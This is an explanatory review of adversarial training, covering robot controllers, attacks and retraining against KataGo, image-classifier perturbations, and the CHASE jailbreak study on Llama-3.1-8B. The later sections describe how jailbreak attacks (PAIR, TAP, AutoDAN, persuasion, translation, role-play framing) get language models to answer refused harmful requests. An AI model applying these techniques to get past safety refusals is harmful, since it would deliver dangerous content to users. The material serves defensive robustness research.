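An adversary trained only to do damage tends to push as hard as it can. In the aircraft experiments, it mostly kept the coefficients at their limits. Two papers by the engineers Taeho Lee and Donghwan Lee penalize the adversary for the force it uses, as H-infinity control does with the disturbance.

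*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* trains a simulated quadrotor against an adversary that can push it in any direction and is penalized in proportion to the square of the force. The test used random horizontal winds, with no adversary. In winds of up to 5 metres per second, the robust controller was slightly less accurate than DDPG, a standard learning method, with a position error of 0.17 metres against 0.13 on the first of three flight paths. In winds of up to 20 metres per second, its error was 0.22 metres and DDPG's was 0.37. DDPG's accuracy in light wind came with larger tilts and oscillations, which made it vulnerable in strong wind.

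The comparison is uneven, though, because the standard methods were trained only with disturbances of up to 5 metres per second. They failed to learn a reasonable policy under stronger ones. The result shows that the adversarial method handles strong wind better than a controller not trained in it, but doesn't isolate the adversary's contribution.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, replace the penalty with a ratio. The adversary tries to maximise

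$$\ln\frac{\text{accumulated cost to the agent}}{\text{accumulated squared force}}$$

If the adversary doubles all its pushes, the ratio's denominator quadruples, so the extra force helps the adversary only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. In a linear system that starts at rest and has a quadratic cost, the cost would exactly quadruple, so the adversary could gain only by improving the direction and timing of its pushes. The ratio resembles the square of the worst-case gain, but it measures the harm done by one learned adversary instead of the worst possible one. For this reason, Lee and Lee say that it carries no formal guarantee.

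The researchers trained 20 controllers with each method on two balancing tasks. They tested the controllers by applying a constant sideways force or changing the masses of the parts. The strongest test force exceeded the adversary's limit. The first task was a double pendulum on a cart, where a fall ends the attempt. The adversary could push with a force of up to 5 during training. At a test force of 4, the ratio method's controllers fell in 8% of attempts, while those of the original comparison methods, including RARL and domain randomization, fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, the ratio method's controllers fell in 78% and the others in at least 87%. The ratio method therefore lost most of its protection soon after the force exceeded the training limit.

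On this task, the method did not worsen performance in ordinary conditions. Its cost without disturbances was 0.08, about a thirtieth of DDPG's, so ordinary training had again stopped far short of its optimum. When the masses were changed, the method did best in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best method.

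The single pendulum is easier to balance, and there the ratio method lost its lead. Lower costs are better:

| Training method | Undisturbed | Constant force of 6 | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance (DDPG) | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Ratio method | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

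Domain randomization, which was trained with changed masses, did best with changed masses and worst under a constant force. RARL was trained against forces of up to 2.5, but under a force of 6 it did no better than a controller trained without disturbances. Without disturbances, the ratio method's cost was three times DDPG's, but its controllers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

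The random-force row tests whether training with random pushes works as well as training against a learned adversary. On the double pendulum, random forces were the best alternative in most tests, and their results averaged over all the mass changes were not statistically distinguishable from the ratio method's. The learned adversary gave clearly better protection against sideways forces. Lee and Lee did not train a new adversary against the finished controllers, so their experiments cannot show whether the ratio method leaves weaknesses that such an adversary would find.

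### Benchmarks that compare many methods

Researchers who invent a method usually also choose its tests. Two benchmarks try to correct for this by running many methods on common tasks.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled *Robust Gymnasium*, a set of more than 60 tasks with disturbances to what the robot senses, what it does and how its surroundings behave. They found that current methods often fell short on hard tasks even with only one of these kinds of disturbance. Their comparison of robust methods provides little evidence about unseen threats, because the disturbances were present in both training and testing. One of the methods compared was trained against an adversary that falsifies the robot's sensor readings. On a door-opening task where the door's distance and handle height changed together, this method was less robust than one designed for such linked changes.

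Gu and colleagues also used a language model as the adversary. Given the task description, the current state and the reward, it generated false sensor readings for a four-legged robot. These hurt the robot's performance more than random noise from the same range, which agrees with the other evidence that random noise is an easy test.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and broadest comparison. It covers 273 test conditions and 17 robust methods, including RARL and domain randomization. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 100 are fixed reference performances for each task. Both robust and standard methods got worse as the test conditions changed more. Robust methods did better at every level of change, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the strongest.

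The threat a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. Training against false sensor readings gave the best results under false readings, and also under disturbed motor commands, which its adversary had never altered. Domain randomization led when the physics changed and also when commands arrived late. In both cases protection extended beyond the training threats, but the results are averages over particular tasks, and Chen and colleagues caution that the rankings depend on the task and on how the tester produces each disturbance. Part of a method's score also comes from the underlying learning algorithm.

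Combined disturbances were much harder to handle. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method that learns by practice and the strongest that learns from recorded data under several changes at once. On Hopper, the changes were to physics, motor commands, outside forces and timing. Both methods fell below half their ordinary score. Delay alone reduced the Hopper score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot falls if it corrects itself too late. The scalar controller in the robust-control example was also vulnerable to delay, and training it against a stronger adversary made it more vulnerable.

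Another of their experiments shows that a robot can earn a high reward while violating safety limits. A simulated robot arm trained with domain randomization opened a drawer as well as one trained with the best method, but it exceeded the allowed strain on its joints in every attempt. The arm trained with the best method, which takes safety limits into account during training, stayed within the allowed strain in 84% of attempts.

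### What a simulator leaves out

In all of these experiments, the adversary and the tester use the same simulator, so they can change only what it represents with a number, such as a mass, a friction coefficient, a force or a delay. If a real joint sticks in a way that the simulator's equations omit, the adversary cannot discover the problem and held-out tests will not include it. Marquis and colleagues narrowed this gap between simulation and reality by taking the adversary's limits from flight data, but they had not yet flight-tested their controller. The quadrotor results also come entirely from simulation. Simulations also do not show how often strong winds or slippery floors will occur, which a designer would need to know to decide whether a given loss in ordinary performance is worth accepting.

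In *HuMBLE* (2026), a project that trains humanoid robots to imitate human movement, the developers learned only from real hardware that they needed to train against some disturbances. They had already randomised link masses, joint friction and other properties in simulation, but when they first ran the finished policy on a real Unitree G1, the ankles were far too stiff. They fixed this by adding randomly uneven ground to the simulation. On another robot, Atlas R1, they randomised joint friction because the real ankle mechanism tended to stick.

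## Attack-and-retrain experiments in simulated sports and Go

Testers of a simulated robot have to guess which forces and changes of physics to include in the attacker class, but in a two-player game the class contains every legal way to play. An opponent that beats the agent more often than equilibrium play would allow has therefore found a weakness that perfect minimax training would have removed. To measure how many such weaknesses remain after training, researchers attack a frozen agent, then retrain it, partly on games or positions from the attack, until it beats that adversary. They then attack the retrained agent with a new adversary, whose win rate and required amount of training show how far the retraining generalised.

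### An opponent that wins by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that another research team had trained to play four simple games in a physics simulator. In one, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The others were penalty kicks, sumo wrestling between humanoids, and sumo wrestling between four-legged robots. The agents had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself or, as here, against old versions of its opponent.

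Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the agent's total. It could observe what the agent did but had no access to the agent's network, and it received a reward only at the end of the game.

The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary in the penalty game also stayed on the ground. In humanoid sumo a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one agent fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other agents the kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

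Gleave and colleagues tested whether the agents would fail against any opponent that behaved strangely, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the blocking game, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the agents there. In penalty kicks, they won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

They also blindfolded the runner, by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game:

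| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 47% | 86% |
| Blindfolded | 78% | about 1% |

The adversary's success depended almost entirely on what the runner could see. Blindfolding the runner would defend it very well against this one opponent, but it makes the runner much worse at its ordinary task. An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average with more information, so the runner was using its observations badly.

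The attack was less effective in four-legged sumo. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because the adversary controls only 15 of the numbers the agent observes, compared with 24 in the humanoid version. Their explanation is plausible, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the comparison does not separate these two possible causes.

### What retraining changed

To defend the runner, Gleave and colleagues trained it further, either against the adversary alone or against an opponent chosen at random from the adversary and the normal blocker. Both methods cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to about 10%.

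The runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against both mostly prevented this, but the normal blocker's share of wins still rose from 48% to 57%. The original runner may have relied on cues that are useful against ordinary opponents but easy for an adversary to manipulate.

New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. They won differently, by lying flat and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging because the adversary apparently could no longer win by confusing the runner from a distance and had to make contact. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it was already vulnerable to tripping before retraining.

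This experiment retrained one runner once, and that runner performed poorly by human standards. A more capable agent might not have such weaknesses.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program searches possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. Even with no search, the network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human.

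There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be robust. It learned by self-play, which is a form of training against an opponent, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Training should expose and eliminate easy exploits, and search should let the program detect a mistake before making it.

The attack adapts KataGo's training method. The adversary starts from a random network and plays against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires being able to run the network on any position, but the adversary has no access to the network's weights. It begins against early, weak versions of KataGo and advances to a stronger one whenever its win rate passes a threshold.

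The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. In Go, two passes in a row end play, and under the computer Go rules KataGo was using, an area does not count as a player's territory if enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones could not avoid capture. The adversary secured a small corner of its own and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed before capturing those stones and lost on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

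Wang and colleagues fixed the weakness with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search. They then repeated the attack on the patched program and found another weakness that was much harder to fix.

### Cyclic groups

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board.

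A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a ring. In the attack, the adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo forms a ring by surrounding it. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which have few liberties and no escape, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the entire ring. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary beat the patched program, playing without search, by 106.5 to 137.5 points on a board with 361 intersections.

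The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched version of KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every human. Wang and colleagues treat this as important evidence, since an attacker that simply played better Go than KataGo would reveal no particular flaw. Human experts have also learned the adversary's method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

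Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile trained an opponent to attack a private replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. So the weakness of strong self-play programs is not limited to one team's attack or to one program.

### Defence by studying positions

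In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Some of these positions came from the adversary's games and others from Go players online. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues studied this defence and two others. The first test of the new networks came from Wang and colleagues, who trained the old adversary further against one of them. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions:

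| KataGo network | Adversarial training | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Cyclic, new variant | 4,096 | 75% |

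The win rates since May 2023 show that more than a year of practice on cyclic positions had not removed KataGo's weakness. They are not evidence that KataGo was getting weaker, because the adversaries differed in how long and how well they had trained. Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary's win rate rose from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that went into the defence. The win rates are highest when KataGo searches less.

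In February 2024 the developer added positions from the two attacks on the December network to the training data (last row of the table). By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 GPU-days (days of work by a single V100 graphics processor) of further training to produce a cyclic adversary that won 75% of games. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising.

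The gift attack exploits superko, a rule that forbids any move that would repeat an earlier board position, and does not involve rings. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently for nothing, and then cannot take one back because of superko, which saves a doomed group of the adversary's. KataGo falls for this even though it trained under the rule and its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues found the attack by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic method, which suggests that other kinds of weakness may be missed because adversaries settle on the first one that works.

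### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Practising hand-picked positions protects against known attacks. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new attacks. They began with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, the agent played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the improved agent. They repeated this nine times.

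Each agent, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because games from every round stayed in its training data. The final agent reliably beat the original adversary and all eight that the earlier rounds had produced.

The adversary from the ninth round, which the agent never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

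Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries outside the sequence, to imitate an attacker who knows nothing of the intermediate agents. One started from an early version of the original adversary, which could beat the undefended network only when that network used a single visit. This is not quite a fresh start, but they consider it equivalent to one because anyone could train such an adversary using the public KataGo network. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the agent. The other adversary won 91% at 512 visits.

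All of these adversaries used cyclic attacks. Across the nine rounds, they varied the size of the ring, its place on the board and especially the stones inside it. One built a very large inner group, several kept it small, and the last tended to form a compact diamond. The adversary trained from the early version left many of its stones open to immediate capture, then threatened to cut the ring at a point where KataGo's stones were only loosely connected. KataGo should have captured something, but it protected the connection and lost the ring on the next move.

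Tseng and colleagues think that a person who can beat one variant of this attack could almost certainly beat the rest, but training the agent on one variant gave it little protection against the next. Retraining in the humanoid game had forced the adversary to find a different kind of attack, whereas in Go the adversary only had to change the details.

The agent also lost some of its strength in ordinary play. The network from before the nine rounds beat the final agent in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each, although preliminary experiments had suggested that this mixture of games would do no harm. Training against the adversaries may not be the only cause, because Tseng and colleagues also turned off several features of KataGo's usual training to keep the software simple.

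### A different network architecture

KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. For example, a method that adds up liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone would work on a chain with two ends, but on a ring the total could go round and count the same liberties again.

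If so, a network that compares distant parts of the board directly might not have the problem. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, in which every patch of the board can draw on information from every other patch. The program learned only from its own games. It reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

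The original adversary loses to amateurs and had never played this transformer, but it still won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

This is good evidence that convolutional networks are not the sole cause. It is weaker evidence about how little compute an attacker needs to defeat a transformer, because this one had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the adversary had trained for more than four times that in total, mostly earlier against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better, and they cite other work in which a hybrid of the two architectures was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

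### What more search bought

A Go program can also defend itself by thinking for longer. This costs no training, but it makes every move more expensive.

| Agent | Adversary | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
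| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, new variant | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Trained from early version | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Second outside adversary | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

Search almost eliminated the two outside attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research for general readers, concludes from the December 2023 results that attacks had become harder to carry out but the defence was still incomplete. Against the strongest cyclic adversaries, KataGo still lost between a quarter and over half of its games with sixteen times as much search.

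More search helps against any opponent, so Tseng and colleagues compared these results with how much extra search each program needs to beat a copy of itself. Beating the strongest adversaries took more search than beating the copy. One plausible reason is that the danger to a large ring may lie many moves ahead, and a search guided by a network that rates the ring as safe will rarely explore the moves that threaten it.

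The table also shows that a tester could easily overestimate robustness. A tester who had trained only the two outside adversaries would have seen win rates of 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits and might have declared the agent safe at that level. But the ninth-round adversary won 59% of its games against the same agent at the same number of visits. None of these adversaries had trained against an agent using more than 512 visits, and Tseng and colleagues do not know why some of the adversaries' methods carry over to deeper search while others don't.

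Training curves are also a poor guide to robustness. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then improved abruptly. In three of the nine rounds the adversary remained weak, which made the agent look robust, but the ninth-round adversary later beat those agents. Another adversary started from a copy of KataGo's network and did not improve in 50 million steps. For part of its training, the gift adversary learned to prolong games to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board, until the researchers counted such games as losses.

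### What the attacks cost

Attackers seem to have a large advantage when their costs appear as a share of the agent's. But that share depends on what counts as the agent's cost. The adversary that won 81% of games took 1,401 GPU-days to train, including its early version. Tseng and colleagues' accounts allow three comparisons:

| Cost on the agent's side | GPU-days | The attack's cost in comparison |
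|---|---|---|
| Everything, including KataGo's original training | 28,296 | 5% |
| The defence, including all the adversaries it used | About 6,600 | 21% |
| The agent's own retraining over nine rounds | 282 | Five times as much |

The 5% figure compares the attack mostly with the training needed to learn Go. The 8% figure for the position-based defence has a similar problem, because well over 99% of KataGo's games in that period were ordinary self-play.

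Over nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 needed to retrain the agent. The agent quickly learns to counter a known attack, but finding the next one takes far more compute. Tseng and colleagues infer that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they recommend work on generating attacks with less compute.

At an average of about 570 GPU-days per attack, as much compute as KataGo's original training used would cover 38 more rounds. Nobody knows whether that would be enough. Rings can differ in size, shape, contents and which other groups are fighting them, and these features combine into a very large number of cases. If each round protects against only a few, 38 rounds would leave most of them undefended. The defender also has to find every weakness that an attacker might, because an attacker needs only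 one.

### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation, now that convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole cause. A program that always plays an opponent with its own strength and habits has little reason to explore odd positions. If neither side tries to capture large rings, the program doesn't learn that they are vulnerable, and a mistaken rule for judging them never causes a loss. This would explain why separately developed programs share the weakness. The humanoid agents fit the same pattern, since none of their self-play opponents won by lying down.

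The case against self-play rests mostly on ruling out other causes, however. Nobody in these studies trained a strong Go program without self-play to see whether the weakness disappeared, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning in general could be at fault. Self-play also cannot explain everything, because the agent still misjudged rings after nearly a fifth of its new games had come from adversaries that build them. Part of the problem must be that the network generalises too little from its examples. Those examples were also narrow, because each adversary mostly repeated one shape.

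These two explanations lead to different remedies. If the main problem is a lack of variety, training against many different opponents should help, as adversary populations sometimes did for simulated robots. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that maintain a collection of strategies, and the method behind DeepNash, a program that approximates equilibrium play in the board game Stratego. If the main problem is poor generalisation, adding opponents will help only slowly, and the network or the way it learns has to change. The experiments so far don't show which problem is the main one, because no one has retrained a Go program on a highly varied set of cyclic attacks.

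The patch for the passing attack is an exception. It worked because its designers could identify exactly which moves were dangerous and forbid them all, so the network did not have to learn a defense. Nobody has published a similarly simple rule for rings of stones.

### Is Go an easy case?

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest settings in which to achieve robustness. KataGo's ordinary play is far above human level, while image classifiers and language models struggled to exceed that level at the time of the paper. The adversary can only place a stone or pass. Because Go is a zero-sum game, playing well against normal opponents need not conflict with playing well against hostile ones. The defenders also had a clear kind of attack to guard against, one that people can explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues conclude that if robustness is out of reach even in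 Go, it will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks.

The argument is strong against the idea that robustness comes automatically with skill, since KataGo was far stronger than any human and still made blunders that an amateur would avoid. It is weaker as a prediction about other systems, because the Go setting favoured the attacker. The adversary could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of KataGo and run KataGo's network on any position. The operator of an online service, by contrast, can limit how many attempts a user makes, watch for suspicious patterns and update the system during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind.

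A Go program also has to move on every turn, and one blunder can lose the game. A language model can decline a request that looks suspicious, though it will then refuse some harmless requests too. Language models can also take instructions in words. A human beginner can resist the cyclic attack after a sentence or two of advice, but KataGo can learn only from positions and games. A verbal rule might not protect a language model against every variant of an attack, and tests with attackers who adapt to the defence address that question more directly.

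### Go since 2025

The best published attacks on KataGo date from 2024, and the program has become stronger since then. In July 2026, a public match tested its strength in ordinary play, and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. Shin had a two-stone advantage in each game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes the deciding game as a steady contest for territory in which Shin avoided complicated fights. Observers had thought that winning even one game would be a good result for him.

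In August, another champion, Ke Jie, told viewers of a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said the player makes chaotic moves, the program follows along, and its play gradually goes wrong. According to Ke, researchers first used weak programs to defeat strong ones, and humans then found they could do the same, even after giving the program a nine-stone advantage. This closely resembles the history of the cyclic attack, but Ke's claim is anecdotal, with no published games and no indication of which current program he meant.

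KataGo has also released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports significantly stronger play at about the same speed and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It does not mention cyclic attacks. The older vision transformer lost to those attacks, so the new architecture alone is not a reason to think the weakness is gone.

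## Experiments with withheld attacks on image classifiers and language models

Every attack on KataGo had to consist of legal moves, so none could fall outside the attacker class. Attackers of image classifiers and language models, however, may use a kind of attack that the developers never considered. Researchers simulate this by sorting known attacks into families, training a model on some families and testing it on others.

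The result depends on how much the withheld attacks differ from the training attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector of manipulated images that was trained on one type of attack and tested on seven others. After training on an attack called FGSM, it scored 99.3% on closely related attacks and 84.4% on a less similar one, using a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. Withholding only the closely related attacks would have made generalization look almost perfect.

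### From one kind of pixel change to another

An adversary against an image classifier alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. During training, the adversary attacks each picture and the classifier learns to label the altered version correctly. A limit on the alteration defines the attacker class. The most common limit, $L_\infty$, lets every pixel change, but only by a small amount. The $L_1$ limit caps the total change, so the adversary can alter a few pixels a lot. The $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes and falls between the two.

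Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared these three kinds of attack with changes to the components that JPEG compression uses and with elastic deformations, which shift parts of the picture as if it were printed on rubber. They used each kind at six or seven strengths on a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. Training against strong elastic deformations made the network more robust to them but less robust to every other kind of attack. Training against $L_2$ changes gave broader protection. It worked slightly less well against $L_\infty$ attacks than training on $L_\infty$ did, but better against every other kind.

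In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, from the same year, Kang and colleagues tested the defences of the time on attacks not used in training, including four new ones, and found little robustness.

Making a classifier robust to one attack can require leaving it vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple task in which a classifier guesses a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier sees one strong feature, which usually equals $y$, and $d$ weak features, each equal to $\eta y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

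Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$. The weak features then add up to about $200$ or $-200$, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses only this sum is right 97.7% of the time. An $L_1$ adversary with a total budget of 2 can move the sum by at most 2, which hardly matters. But an $L_\infty$ adversary that shifts every feature by 0.04 moves it by 400, turning a typical $200$ into $-200$. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, a shift of 0.04 cannot change that feature's sign, but the $L_1$ adversary can use its whole budget there and turn $+1$ into $-1$. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average less than 50% error across these two attacks, which is the error rate of random guessing.

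Real pictures are less extreme. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, a classifier trained against $L_\infty$ changes got 71.0% right under $L_\infty$ attack. The table shows what happened when the attacker could also use a second kind of attack:

| Second kind of attack | Trained on $L_\infty$ only, worse attack for each picture | Trained on both, worse attack for each picture | Trained on both, attacks blended |
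|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ changes | 16.4% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Small rotations and shifts | 8.7% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Training on both attacks restored most of the lost accuracy. In the last column, the attacker splits a fixed budget between the two attacks, for example using half the usual pixel change and half the usual rotation. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for linear classifiers, blending $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes doesn't help the attacker, but blending pixel changes with rotations can. The neural networks behaved similarly. A model can therefore withstand each of two attacks separately and still fail against a mixture of them.

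Training on several attacks can also produce false robustness. On pictures of handwritten digits, one model trained this way resisted attacks that follow the gradient of the classifier's error, but attacks that do not use the gradient cut its accuracy to about half. The model had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which flattens the gradient and leaves gradient-following attacks without a direction to search. It had overfitted to the adversary's search method, even though the attacks that beat it were inside the attacker class.

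Robustness to withheld attacks remains an unsolved problem for image classifiers. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several threats, new training objectives, larger models and combinations of models, and judges their gains limited. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained classifiers still protect mainly against the attacks they trained on. Cleaning the image with a generative model before classifying it worked better against new kinds of attack, but adversarial training worked better against other attacks of the kind used in training. The paper proposes its own cleaning method, so its comparison is not neutral. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) sets up a broader test, training classifiers on $L_\infty$ changes and testing them on 23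 kinds of artificial alteration. It cautions that, for classifiers trained from scratch, robustness to common artificial alterations only weakly predicts robustness to natural changes in images.

### CHASE: an attacker that starts without templates

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers can train a model on a list of known jailbreaks, but the model may learn only what those jailbreaks look like. In CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues instead trained an attacking model without giving it examples to copy. They instructed it only to rewrite a harmful request while keeping the intent.

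The attacker wrote eight versions of each request, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The score was a product:

$$R = S \times I$$

$S$ is zero if the defending model refuses. Otherwise it is the average of two ratings, between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. $I$ is a rating, also between 0 and 1, of how well the answer serves the original request. Multiplying $S$ by $I$ stops the attacker from earning reward by turning the request into a harmless one. A detailed answer to the wrong question might have $S=1$ and $I=0$, so the product would be 0. Averaging them would give 0.5.

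The defender was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained it on about 800 harmful requests and about 800 successful rewrites. They first used reinforcement learning, scoring any refusal above any compliance. This method relies on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it teaches the defender nothing when all the sampled answers comply and score zero. After this stage, the defender refused only 48% of the rewrites. The researchers then sampled many answers, kept the best refusals and trained the defender to imitate them, together with ordinary helpful answers to harmless prompts.

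The test used five families of jailbreaks that neither model had trained on. In PAIR, an attacking model revises its prompt based on the target's replies. TAP searches a tree of revisions, AutoDAN mutates prompts over many generations, PAP uses persuasion techniques, and the last family translates requests into languages with little training data. The harm score is zero for a refusal and otherwise $(c+s-2)/8$, where $c$ and $s$ rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is.

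For comparison, Markasserithodi and colleagues ran the same defender training on PAIR prompts instead of the attacker's rewrites. The table averages the harm scores over two sets of requests:

| Attack family | Undefended | Trained on PAIR | CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
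| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

CHASE reduced the harm score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR. The gap was wider on the four attack families that neither defender had seen, where CHASE cut the score by 51% and training on PAIR cut it by 9%. Most of the PAIR-trained model's improvement was against PAIR itself, so a developer who tested it only on PAIR would have measured a 79% reduction.

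Markasserithodi and colleagues think that the attacker rediscovered framings common to many jailbreaks, such as fiction and role-play. This is plausible, but it would mean that the withheld families were more familiar than they seem. The comparison doesn't show that the attacker has to start without templates, since a varied collection of known jailbreaks might have worked as well. JailbreakBench, one of the two sets of test requests, was also a source of the attacker's training requests, so some requests in that set may have been familiar, although the attack methods were not.

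The defence was weakest against PAIR, which adapts to the defender's replies. On JailbreakBench, the defended model refused 11% of PAIR's prompts, the same as the undefended model. The defended model's harm score fell only because its answers were less useful. Recorded PAIR prompts, reused from attacks on other models, never succeeded against it, so a test that relied on them would have missed this weakness. Fixed role-play prompts written by people succeeded 27.8% of the time.

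The slight rise in the harm score for translated requests came with a fall in refusals on JailbreakBench, from 92% to 77%. The PAIR-trained model had a similar rise in harm score, so the likely cause is the fine-tuning itself rather than the particular attacks in the training data. Markasserithodi and colleagues also suspect the fine-tuning.

### What the protection cost

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 everyday prompts, but this was an easy test of over-refusal because the prompts came from Alpaca, the dataset that also supplied the helpful answers in the defender's training.

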